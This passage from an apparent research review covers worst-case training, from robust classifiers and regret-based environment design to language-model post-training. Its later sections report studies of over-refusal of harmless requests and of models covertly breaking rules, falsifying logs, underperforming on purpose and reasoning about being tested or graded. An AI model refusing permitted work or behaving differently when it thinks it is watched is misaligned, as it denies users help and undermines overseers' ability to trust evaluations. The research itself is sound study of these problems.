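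A classifier that reports exactly 0.5 everywhere achieves the lowest error rate, so the problem affects only classifiers that come close to doing this. Without an attacker, a surrogate is consistent exactly when every classifier that minimises it also minimises the error rate. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that this equivalence fails under attack. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) connects the problem to ties, where an attack leaves the two classes exactly equally likely. If there is essentially only one best robust classifier, some worst attack almost never produces a tie. In the example with the blurry pictures, the classes are tied at M, and always answering "dog" is no better than never answering it.

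All these results concern labels. The classifier that reported 0.49 and 0.51 had nearly the best probabilities for inputs under attack but still chose labels badly. In the measurement example, the robust classifier chose the best labels, with or without an attack, but reported 0.73 for untouched measurements that came from dogs 88 percent of the time. Proving that a surrogate is consistent or inconsistent therefore does not establish whether a classifier's probabilities are right.

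## Agents trained on adversarially chosen environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An adversary can make training harder by choosing the whole situation in which the agent practises, such as the layout of a maze or the friction of a road. Researchers call each situation a level.

The simplest way to choose levels is to draw them at random from a fixed distribution, which is known as domain randomization. The agent then gets little practice on rare, difficult levels. Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020, called unsupervised environment design, in which a program known as the teacher picks levels according to how the agent is doing. A teacher that looks for the levels where the agent scores lowest often produces unsolvable ones, as Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) note in *No Regrets*. Most teachers therefore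 look for high regret, the gap between the agent's expected return U and the best possible return on the same level θ:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}U_\theta(\pi')-U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A maze with no route to the goal has zero regret, because no policy could do better. The main theoretical result, restated in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is that if training reaches an equilibrium between teacher and agent, the agent's highest regret over all levels is as low as any policy can make it.

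### When the choice of levels changes the implied belief

The teacher's choices also determine how often the agent meets each feature of the world. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, work out when this matters. Let τ be everything the agent has observed and done so far in a level. The true expected return of a policy from that point is

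$$\bar V(\pi\mid\tau)\ \propto\ \sum_\theta \bar P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta)$$

where P̄(θ) is the true frequency of levels of type θ. Training on the teacher's levels replaces P̄(θ) with the teacher's own frequencies. If the history τ fits only one θ, the sum has a single term and the replacement cannot change which policy is best. The shift can matter only when the history leaves some feature uncertain and the best action depends on it. (This assumes that the teacher sometimes shows every kind of level that occurs in reality.)

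The dashboard warning raised the driver's credence in ice from 0.10 to 0.50. If a teacher showed her ice on half of all mornings, she would learn to respond to the warning as if ice had a probability of 0.90. But if she could see the ice, it would make no difference how often the teacher had shown it to her. An agent's value estimates, which predict its future return and are the closest thing it has to a forecast, shift in the same way as its actions.

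### Apple or banana

Jiang and colleagues first tested this with an agent that moves through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last one. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level indicates which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple is correct in 70 percent of levels, so always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct in more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77 percent.

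Minimax regret gives a different answer. In the last room alone, an agent that eats the apple with probability x has a regret of 3(1 − x) when the apple is correct and 10x when the banana is correct. The larger of the two is minimized at x = 3/13, where both equal about 2.31. At this equilibrium, the teacher makes the apple correct with probability 10/13, or about 0.77, which leaves the agent indifferent between the fruits.

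Neither probability depends on the true figure of 70 percent. With that figure, the minimax regret agent earns 2.79 on average, slightly less than 3.0. If the apple were correct 95 percent of the time, the same policy would earn 1.04, compared with 2.85 for always choosing the apple.

In the experiment, the teacher did not settle at this equilibrium. The share of levels in which the apple was correct swung widely, and the agent it trained performed worst. Domain randomization used the right frequencies but gave the agent too little help with the rooms and doors, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. The agent did best when the teacher controlled the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at its true frequency, a method Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding. It learned to choose the banana and could also handle more rooms.

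### Black ice

Naive grounding prevents the teacher from arranging extra practice with the hidden feature, which is a drawback when that feature affects more than the final reward. Jiang and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated racing car. Any tile of the track may have black ice, which the car cannot see and which prevents it from accelerating or braking. The probability of ice per tile varies between tracks, following a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6 percent. The car's return depends on how much of the track it covers and how quickly.

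"Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design" trained cars in four ways and tested them on Formula 1 circuits that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. One method was a regret-based curriculum, robust prioritized level replay, which stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. Another was SAMPLR, the paper's corrected version of that curriculum. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

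| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Regret-based curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true distribution, the regret-based curriculum scored 543 (standard error 21), clearly below SAMPLR's 616 (standard error 6). It also scored below domain randomization, but that difference is less certain because domain randomization's standard error was 23. Naive grounding did as well as SAMPLR at the true ice rate but scored lower on icier tracks.

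In Jiang and colleagues' driving experiment, the regret-based curriculum exposed the car to less ice than domain randomization did, whereas their introductory example was an overly pessimistic car that drives slowly in fair weather because it has practised so much on ice. They suggest that the teacher chose ice-free tracks more often because those tracks allow higher returns, so driving them badly produces more regret. The test results fit this explanation, since an overcautious car should have done comparatively well on the iciest tracks, but this one did worst at every ice rate.

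A worst-case objective therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent pessimistic. When the objective is regret, the worst case is the level where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible, and that level may have good conditions. The experiment measured only returns and exposure to ice, so it doesn't show whether any part of the network represented a probability of ice.

### Difficult situations with the true odds

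SAMPLR lets the teacher choose difficult levels but changes what the agent learns from them. Suppose the teacher picks a track with ice on 40 percent of its tiles, and the car has slid on four of the first ten. A belief model starts from the true Beta(1, 15) distribution and updates on this history to get Beta(5, 21). The probability of ice on the next tile is then 0.19, compared with 0.40 on the teacher's track.

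A second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion and redraws the ice according to this posterior. The car chooses an action based on what it observes on the teacher's track. The second simulator applies that action and returns a reward and a next state, which the car learns from. The car itself continues along the teacher's track, where the process repeats at the next step. It therefore gets a lot of practice in situations that follow frequent sliding, but it learns the consequences of its actions with their true probabilities.

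In the disease example, a developer could correct a classifier's odds after training. A driving policy outputs actions instead of odds, so the developer has to make the correction during training.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the optimum on the levels with the highest regret, the policy is within ε of the best achievable result on every level, judged by the true odds. Ordinary training guarantees this only on average. For example, a policy that loses 50 points on one icy day in a hundred, and none on other days, has an average loss of 0.5.

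The method requires a simulator that can reset to any given state, and a way to compute or learn the posterior. It also requires the true distribution of the hidden feature, or samples to estimate it from, but people often choose a worst-case objective when they don't know that distribution. The driving experiment used a perfect second simulator and an exact posterior, so it doesn't show how much errors in either would matter.

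### Robust Markov decision processes

A planner can also put the worst case into its model of the world. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces these transition probabilities with an ambiguity set 𝒫 and seeks the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

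The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives less weight to later rewards r. Solvers for ordinary decision processes work one step at a time, valuing each state by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

The step-by-step method takes a separate worst case for every state and action, so it suits a rectangular set of transition probabilities, meaning one that contains every combination of the values it allows for separate states and actions. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for closed sets, the method gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount only if the set is rectangular once its mixtures are included. If the set isn't rectangular, even finding the worst-case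 return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an efficient method for one useful exception, in which a single bound limits the total error in the transition probabilities.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how harmful the assumption can be. An agent has two buttons. In one possible world, the first button leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the second to a bad state with a reward of 0. In the other, the buttons are swapped. Either way, the agent then returns to the start and chooses again.

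If one of these worlds holds permanently, the agent can press a button at random, see what happens, and press the right one from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of 4.29. If an adversary can swap the buttons before each choice, the last result doesn't help predict the next one, and the agent can do no better than press at random forever, for a return of 2.37. The formula above also treats the two buttons as unrelated. Its worst case is that both lead to the bad state, so the guaranteed return is zero.

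Grand-Clément proves that planning with the formula is equivalent to facing an adversary that changes the transition probabilities at every step, after seeing the agent's state and action. This adversary is like the bookie in the late game. Just as the two-bit agent lost the information about how often Y occurs, the agent with the buttons loses the information that one of them always works. It has nothing to gain from learning, because it implicitly believes that past results don't predict future ones.

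In real problems, uncertainty about one state is often linked to uncertainty about others. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of patients whose genetic background affects many stages of an illness, so that evidence from one stage bears on the others. Their adversary must choose one world at the start and keep to it, and they measure the long-run average reward. They show that any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero in every possible world is optimal in the worst case. In the button example, such an algorithm earns an average of 1/2 per step, while pressing at random earns 1/4.

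The result holds only if, roughly, an early mistake can't permanently cut the agent off from better states. Learning algorithms of this kind also keep exploring, so their total reward can fall ever further behind the total implied by the guaranteed average. Wang and Si's agent instead follows the best policy for the worst-case world while continually testing whether its observations fit that world. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm for a time. This keeps the expected shortfall below a fixed limit.

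### When minimax regret stops teaching

An agent that cannot see some feature of a level may have regret that training cannot remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how this can stop the agent from learning. In the paper's example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with a goal hidden at the left or right end. The agent gains 1 if it chooses correctly and loses 1 otherwise. Its best policy is to choose at random, which earns 0 on average. An agent that could see the goal would earn 1, so the regret is 1. Other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, so their regret cannot exceed 0.9.

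At equilibrium, the teacher shows only the T-mazes, with the goal on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half. An agent that picks a side at random there and wanders aimlessly in ordinary mazes still satisfies minimax regret. Similarly, when old patients had the highest loss under group DRO, the model could overstate the risk to young patients without raising the worst-group loss.

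Beukman and colleagues constrain the agent's behaviour further by playing the game repeatedly. After the first equilibrium, they fix the agent's behaviour in every history that could occur on the levels the teacher used. The teacher then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the agent may change its behaviour only in other histories. The rounds continue until the teacher has used every level. The worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next, and the original guarantee still holds. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, clearly outperformed standard regret-based training in environments with high irreducible regret, although going through every level is infeasible in large environments.

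They also prove that the resulting policy acts like a Bayesian whose prior comes from the regret game. The refinement specifies behaviour that minimax regret left open, but it does not correct the implied belief about hidden features. In the last room of the fruit task, only one policy satisfies minimax regret, so the refined agent would still eat the apple 3 times in 13, however often the apple was correct.

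### Teachers that can only estimate regret

All these results assume that the teacher can compute the agent's regret. Computing regret requires knowing the best policy for each level, so practical teachers use substitutes, such as the gap between the agent's highest return so far on a level and its current estimate of its return there. Rutherford and colleagues tested two common substitutes in a robot navigation task and found that they tracked the agent's success rate more closely than its regret. The teacher therefore spent much of training on levels that the agent had already mastered.

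They propose choosing levels by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. Choosing levels this way did better than existing regret-based methods in four environments, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted it. But learnability also doesn't account for how common a level is in reality, so it can shift the agent's implied beliefs in the same way. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) keeps regret as the target and offers an estimate that better identifies difficult levels.

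The agent's own training can also break down. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on physics puzzles for two billion steps. On the most complex puzzles, the teacher kept prioritizing levels with low learnability. Meanwhile, the network's parameters grew, and its value estimates became worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting parameter size and changing how the network predicts value improved results, even though the teacher's rule stayed the same.

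These findings make it risky to infer a trained agent's implied belief from the theory. The levels it trained on may match neither the true distribution nor the least favourable one, as happened with the car that trained on too little ice.

### Rare levels and learned goals

Overrepresenting rare levels can also prevent goal misgeneralization, a serious mistake in which an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

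In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare training for average return with training for minimax regret, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1 percent of training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return could therefore produce this mouse, which might fail completely once the cheese moves. Under minimax regret, the teacher would show the mouse the levels where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.02 of the minimax regret optimum is within 0.02 of the best return on any distribution of levels.

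This guarantee assumes that the agent can see the whole level, including the cheese. Jiang and colleagues argue that, under the same condition, changing how often each level appears does not distort the best policy. The teacher can show the mouse any number of unusual mazes, because the mouse does not need to guess where the cheese is. If the agent can see only part of the level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

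In experiments with this task, domain randomization produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 percent of training levels had the cheese outside the corner. For regret-based methods, 1 percent or less was enough. The most flexible teacher, when given the exact regret, succeeded in all three of the study's environments at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

When the same teacher used estimated regret in a harder task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, it failed and did worse than domain randomization. The agent is unlikely to reach high returns by chance on that task's unusual levels, so an estimate based on the best return so far underestimates its regret there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels. If the designer specified it badly there, the teacher would give the agent extra practice at the wrong goal.

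## Language models trained on attacks and staged tests

Developers of language models also choose training situations because the current model handles them badly. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning it imitates example conversations, and in reinforcement learning it earns reward for responses that score well. Some post-training prompts are designed to get harmful help from the model. Others stage a scenario in which the model could gain by deceiving someone.

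Attacks and staged tests are probably much more common in training than in ordinary use, so a model might come to overestimate how often users are malicious or how often it is being tested. By Jiang and colleagues' argument about black ice, this mismatch should matter only when the prompt leaves it unclear whether the user is malicious or the situation is a test. Suppose 1 percent of people who ask how to open a lock without its key are burglars, but half of the training examples of this question come with a refusal because a burglar supposedly sent them. A model trained with log loss learns to refuse half the time, as if half of the people asking were burglars. The base-rate correction for the disease classifier would restore the 1 percent, but a developer can't apply it directly to a chat model's output, which is a refusal or an answer rather than odds.

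### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available models on four sets of prompts. They used two of those models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to classify the responses as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26 percent for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.70 percent for Airavata-7B.

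If models differed only in how suspicious they were, the ones that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship (r = −0.032). DeepSeek-R1-7B did comply with 29.71 percent of harmful requests, as a trusting model would. But Airavata-7B still complied with 11.70 percent, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80 percent of harmless requests while complying with only 0.16 percent of harmful ones. With 21 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. The two judges agreed closely about refusals but disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe.

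Many of the refusals look more like reactions to certain words than suspicion of the user. Llama-3-8B refused to help plan a website for debates about free speech and to respond to someone who had only said they were proud to be Jewish. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to safety training that pairs whole prompts with refusals. A request for help with a fake testimonial video has a harmful aim but contains harmless phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me". If training pairs such prompts only with refusals, any of these harmless phrases can become a signal to refuse, which Xue and colleagues call a refusal trigger.

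In a test of this, GPT-4o removed the harmful aim from each harmful training prompt and kept the rest. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 4 percent of these harmless prompts. After training only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused all of them. When ordinary harmless examples received 80 percent of the weight in the training loss, it still refused 71 percent. It refused 45 percent of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details.

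This pattern is hard to explain as a judgment about intent. The close copy of the filing-cabinet prompt says the access is legal, and the loosest paraphrase leaves this out. A model estimating the user's intent should have rated the paraphrase as more suspicious, but across the whole set the paraphrases drew fewer refusals.

The explanation also suggests a fix. Xue and colleagues built 248 harmless training prompts from the triggers and compared them with about 22,000 general ones. The Llama model refused 96 percent of a set of school maths problems after training with the general prompts, but only 1 percent after training with the trigger-based ones. The refusal rate on difficult borderline prompts fell less, from almost 100 percent to 59 percent, and compliance with one set of harmful prompts rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. The models were small, their training data was narrow, and the researchers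 counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the effect in commercial assistants may be much smaller.

Correct labels don't fully prevent the problem. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied training data that included harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. For a lookalike x, let y′ be a refusal and y the correct answer. A small training step of size η on harmful prompts changes the model's preference for refusing x by about

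$$\Delta\big[\log p(y'\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x)\big]\ \approx\ \eta\,\langle g'-g,\ \bar g\rangle$$

Here ḡ is the average gradient from the harmful prompts, and g′ and g are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse x and to answer it. The angle brackets measure how much two gradients point in the same direction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts resembled g′ more than g, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also tended to teach the model to refuse the lookalikes. Harmful prompts and lookalikes were visibly separate in a middle layer of the network but overlapped more in later layers, so the model seems to detect the difference and then lose much of it before it answers. Chen and colleagues propose removing the shared component from the lookalikes' training updates and training the network to keep the two kinds of prompt apart.

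### Bad intent, costly errors or surface cues

A model might refuse harmless requests because it overestimates how many users mean harm, because training has made it treat a harmful answer as extremely costly, or because it reacts to surface cues. An ideal decision-maker would refuse a prompt x when

$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}\ >\ \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{\text{refuse}}}{C_{\text{comply}}}$$

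where π is the share of requests that are harmful, C_refuse is the cost of refusing a harmless request and C_comply is the cost of complying with a harmful one. An inflated estimate of bad intent raises π, and a high cost of error raises C_comply. Both lower the right side, so refusals alone cannot tell them apart, just as a year of watching two drivers fit snow chains could not reveal which of them thought ice was common. Surface cues distort the left side, because the model treats a harmless phrase as evidence of harm.

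Signal detection theory can separately measure how well a model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests (d′) and how reluctant the model is to refuse (c). Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to 13 models while varying the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These instructions changed c much more than d′. On average, c was 0.553 when the instructions prioritized helpful answers and 0.302 when they prioritized refusing unsafe requests, and c fell between these two conditions in every model.

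For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 percent and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 percent. An ideal decision-maker would make the same change if its prior odds of harm rose by a factor of 1.8, or if it came to regard complying with a harmful request as 1.8 times as bad. By contrast, d′ depended mainly on the model, which helps explain why over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost unrelated in the audit. There is less evidence for the three commercial models, which faced only about 30 requests under each instruction.

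Matched prompts can help isolate surface cues. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) provides sets of prompts with the same underlying task but harmless, ambiguous or malicious intent. Current models had trouble adjusting their help to the intent. A complementary test would keep the intent fixed and change only the wording, which should not affect how a model responds if it judges intent well.

To tell whether a model overestimates the chance of harm or treats harm as especially bad, researchers need to measure its estimate. They could ask the model in a separate conversation how likely the sender of a prompt is to mean harm, much as Yamin and colleagues did with diagnoses, and compare its answers with the true frequency of harmful intent. They could then change the stakes, which should affect the model's decision but not the probability it states.

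Telling the model how common malicious users are would be less informative, because models often misuse base rates. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written various texts, and told them what share of the texts came from an AI. When this share changed, the base models shifted their odds too little, and most of the post-trained models shifted them too much.

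Evidence from inside a model gives some support to the idea that it acts on a belief about the user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal of the user's intent in Llama-3.1-8B that predicted refusals with 88 percent accuracy. When they changed this signal from malicious to harmless, refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 percent. But the signal also tracked how tolerant of errors the user seemed, so the change may also have affected how bad a mistake seemed. The belief that users are malicious did not seem inflated in general, since all three models in the study treated the average user as harmless with a confidence of 0.98.

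A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of what it believes. Kim and Kumar argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) that reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined response. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning seldom explored anything harmful, and when it did, the final answer tended to become harmful too. If a model writes that a user seems malicious, it may only be repeating a phrase that usually comes before a refusal.

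Surface cues are the best supported of the three explanations, because Xue and colleagues produced over-refusal by changing the training data and reduced it by adding matched examples. None of these studies compares a model's stated probability of bad intent with the true frequency, and none isolates how heavily the model weighs errors.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI has changed its safety training so that a model's response depends less on the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the older approach, in which a model either complied fully or refused, depending on the prompt's apparent intent. This made the model sensitive to wording. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one but refused the blunter one.

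The newer approach, called safe completions, scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose a detailed answer to an ambiguous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview, regardless of what share of the people asking intend harm. If a user clearly states a harmful purpose, the model should still refuse.

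Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts that could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful. With this approach, the model doesn't have to estimate how common malicious users are. The safety score still includes some caution, because it reflects OpenAI's policy on how much detail is too much. But people can read and debate a written policy more easily than a model's hidden estimate of its users.

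### Recognising a test

Developers also need to know whether a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that thinks it is in a test may behave well for that reason, or badly because it assumes its actions have no real consequences.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to apply a written specification that forbids secretly breaking rules, using situations that tempted them to do so. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. The share of responses in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent in o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent in o4-mini. Further experiments with o3 showed that such reasoning makes covert actions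 less likely, so the models may have improved partly because they recognised the tests.

The same study contains strong evidence that the staged training does not fully explain the increase. Stated awareness of evaluation also rose, from 2.0 to 20.6 percent, in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

In a follow-up for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that this run was part of o3's development, before any safety training. The increase appeared in alignment tests, which check for bad behaviour. In capability tests, the model never falsely said that it was in an alignment test. The follow-up also tracks metagaming, a broader habit in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it. Metagaming increased in both kinds of test. Reinforcement learning may encourage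 it on any task, because working out how it will be graded helps a model earn reward.

The later alignment training had mixed effects on metagaming, which fell slightly on an impossible coding task, from 62 to 58 percent, but rose from 24 to 55 percent on a test of deliberate underperformance. On a test of whether the model would falsify logs, it fell from 55 to 3 percent. OpenAI had not yet determined whether the model had stopped reasoning this way on the log test or had only stopped writing it down.

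Models may learn to tell tests from ordinary conversations even earlier. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models, including two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. They looked for an internal signal that separates test questions from real users' prompts. The base Olmo models already had one. It became considerably more accurate after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed almost the same. The share of responses with any hint of test awareness, when the models answered questions from an honesty test, followed a similar path at first:

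| Olmo 3 model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

So the distinction doesn't originate in reinforcement learning on staged tests. The internal signal may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions differ from chat messages in many ways. The signal also hardly predicted which individual prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. A developer who counts only mentions of a test will therefore miss much of what a model represents.

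### Correct guesses and false alarms

A model is right when it says during a test that it is being tested. The rise from 2.0 to 20.6 percent therefore made the model's statements more accurate, although it was inconvenient for the testers. A model is miscalibrated only if it suspects a test too often in real use, or too rarely in tests, given how common tests are among conversations of that kind.

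*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.2's replies in a simulated deployment with real traffic and with conventional tests. In a simulated deployment, a new model writes the next reply in real conversations that users had with an earlier model.

| What GPT-5.2 did | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
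| Labelled the conversation a test when asked | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight | 61.87–76.03% | 0.12% |

In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

The 5.38 percent comes from separate copies of GPT-5.2 that labelled finished conversations, so it does not measure how often the model suspects a test during a conversation. Many of these false alarms involved schoolwork or users informally trying out the model. Still, if 1 in 1,000 conversations were a test, fewer than 2 percent of those labelled as tests would be tests. The copies seem to have relied on format, with little adjustment for how rare tests are in ordinary traffic. In real conversations, the model's own reasoning contained a false alarm about an alignment test only about once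 in 5,600 samples. OpenAI's follow-up reports similarly low rates of metagaming, at about 0.01 percent of conversations in its internal coding traffic and 0.03 percent of replies in ChatGPT.

Some apparent false alarms about being tested are correct guesses. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models often identified their situation as an evaluation even when the system prompt described the users as real. These prompts came from researchers, so the models were right.

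*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses records of real coding work to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If a task makes the model suspect a test both during testing and in real use, the model is miscalibrated in real use, but its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to how it behaves there.

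Other developers report different patterns. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use, except on attack prompts. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal states largely distinguished tests from real use, and this awareness had modest effects on its behaviour. This looks more like growing skill at recognising tests than suspicion of every conversation.

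None of these studies measures false alarms in real traffic before and after training on staged tests. The 2025 experiment showed that such training can increase stated awareness in other tests, but it is still unknown whether it makes models wrongly suspect real users of testing them.

### Overconfidence with other causes

Post-training also usually raises a language model's confidence in ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training often lowers an image classifier's confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. The calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 0.017 to 0.264, and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 0.018 to 0.262. The post-trained models often gave near-certain probabilities to claims they had made up.

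Training can push a model to act as if it were certain even without attacks or staged tests. If a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it does best by always giving the answer it thinks most likely, even if its credence in that answer is only 0.7. Log loss doesn't have this effect, but scoring by the absolute gap similarly gave a forecaster a reason to exaggerate.

Experiments fit this explanation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made overconfidence worse. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibrated confidence in a Qwen3 model.

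*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) discusses further causes of poor calibration. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing even when very unsure. Models also learn to agree with users, and their confidence may follow the user's opinion instead of the evidence. The chat format adds to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that post-trained models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, and it offers a remedy that needs no retraining.

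*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. The task is narrow, but the result shows why a developer should check a model's stated probability of bad intent before treating it as a credence.

The same model can be overconfident about facts and too cautious about requests. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that Apple's on-device model refused 18.4 percent of harmless inputs in a summarising task, while comparable models refused none. Apple's model also confidently made up answers to questions with false premises. A general shift towards caution would explain the refusals but not the invented answers.

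Post-training can also distort a model's answers even when the model's internal states still contain the relevant information. In Laubrock's experiments, simple classifiers could distinguish human texts from AI texts well using the models' internal states, but the models themselves could not do so well in their answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. However, post-training improved the models' judgments of whether negated statements were true. Several base models had represented the truth internally without using it in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers.

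To attribute any part of a model's miscalibration to hostile prompts or staged tests, a developer would have to train two copies that differ only in that material and compare their forecasts. In most cases, outsiders cannot see even the overall effect of post-training on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

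## Infra-Bayesianism: a worst-case theory of agents with consistent updating

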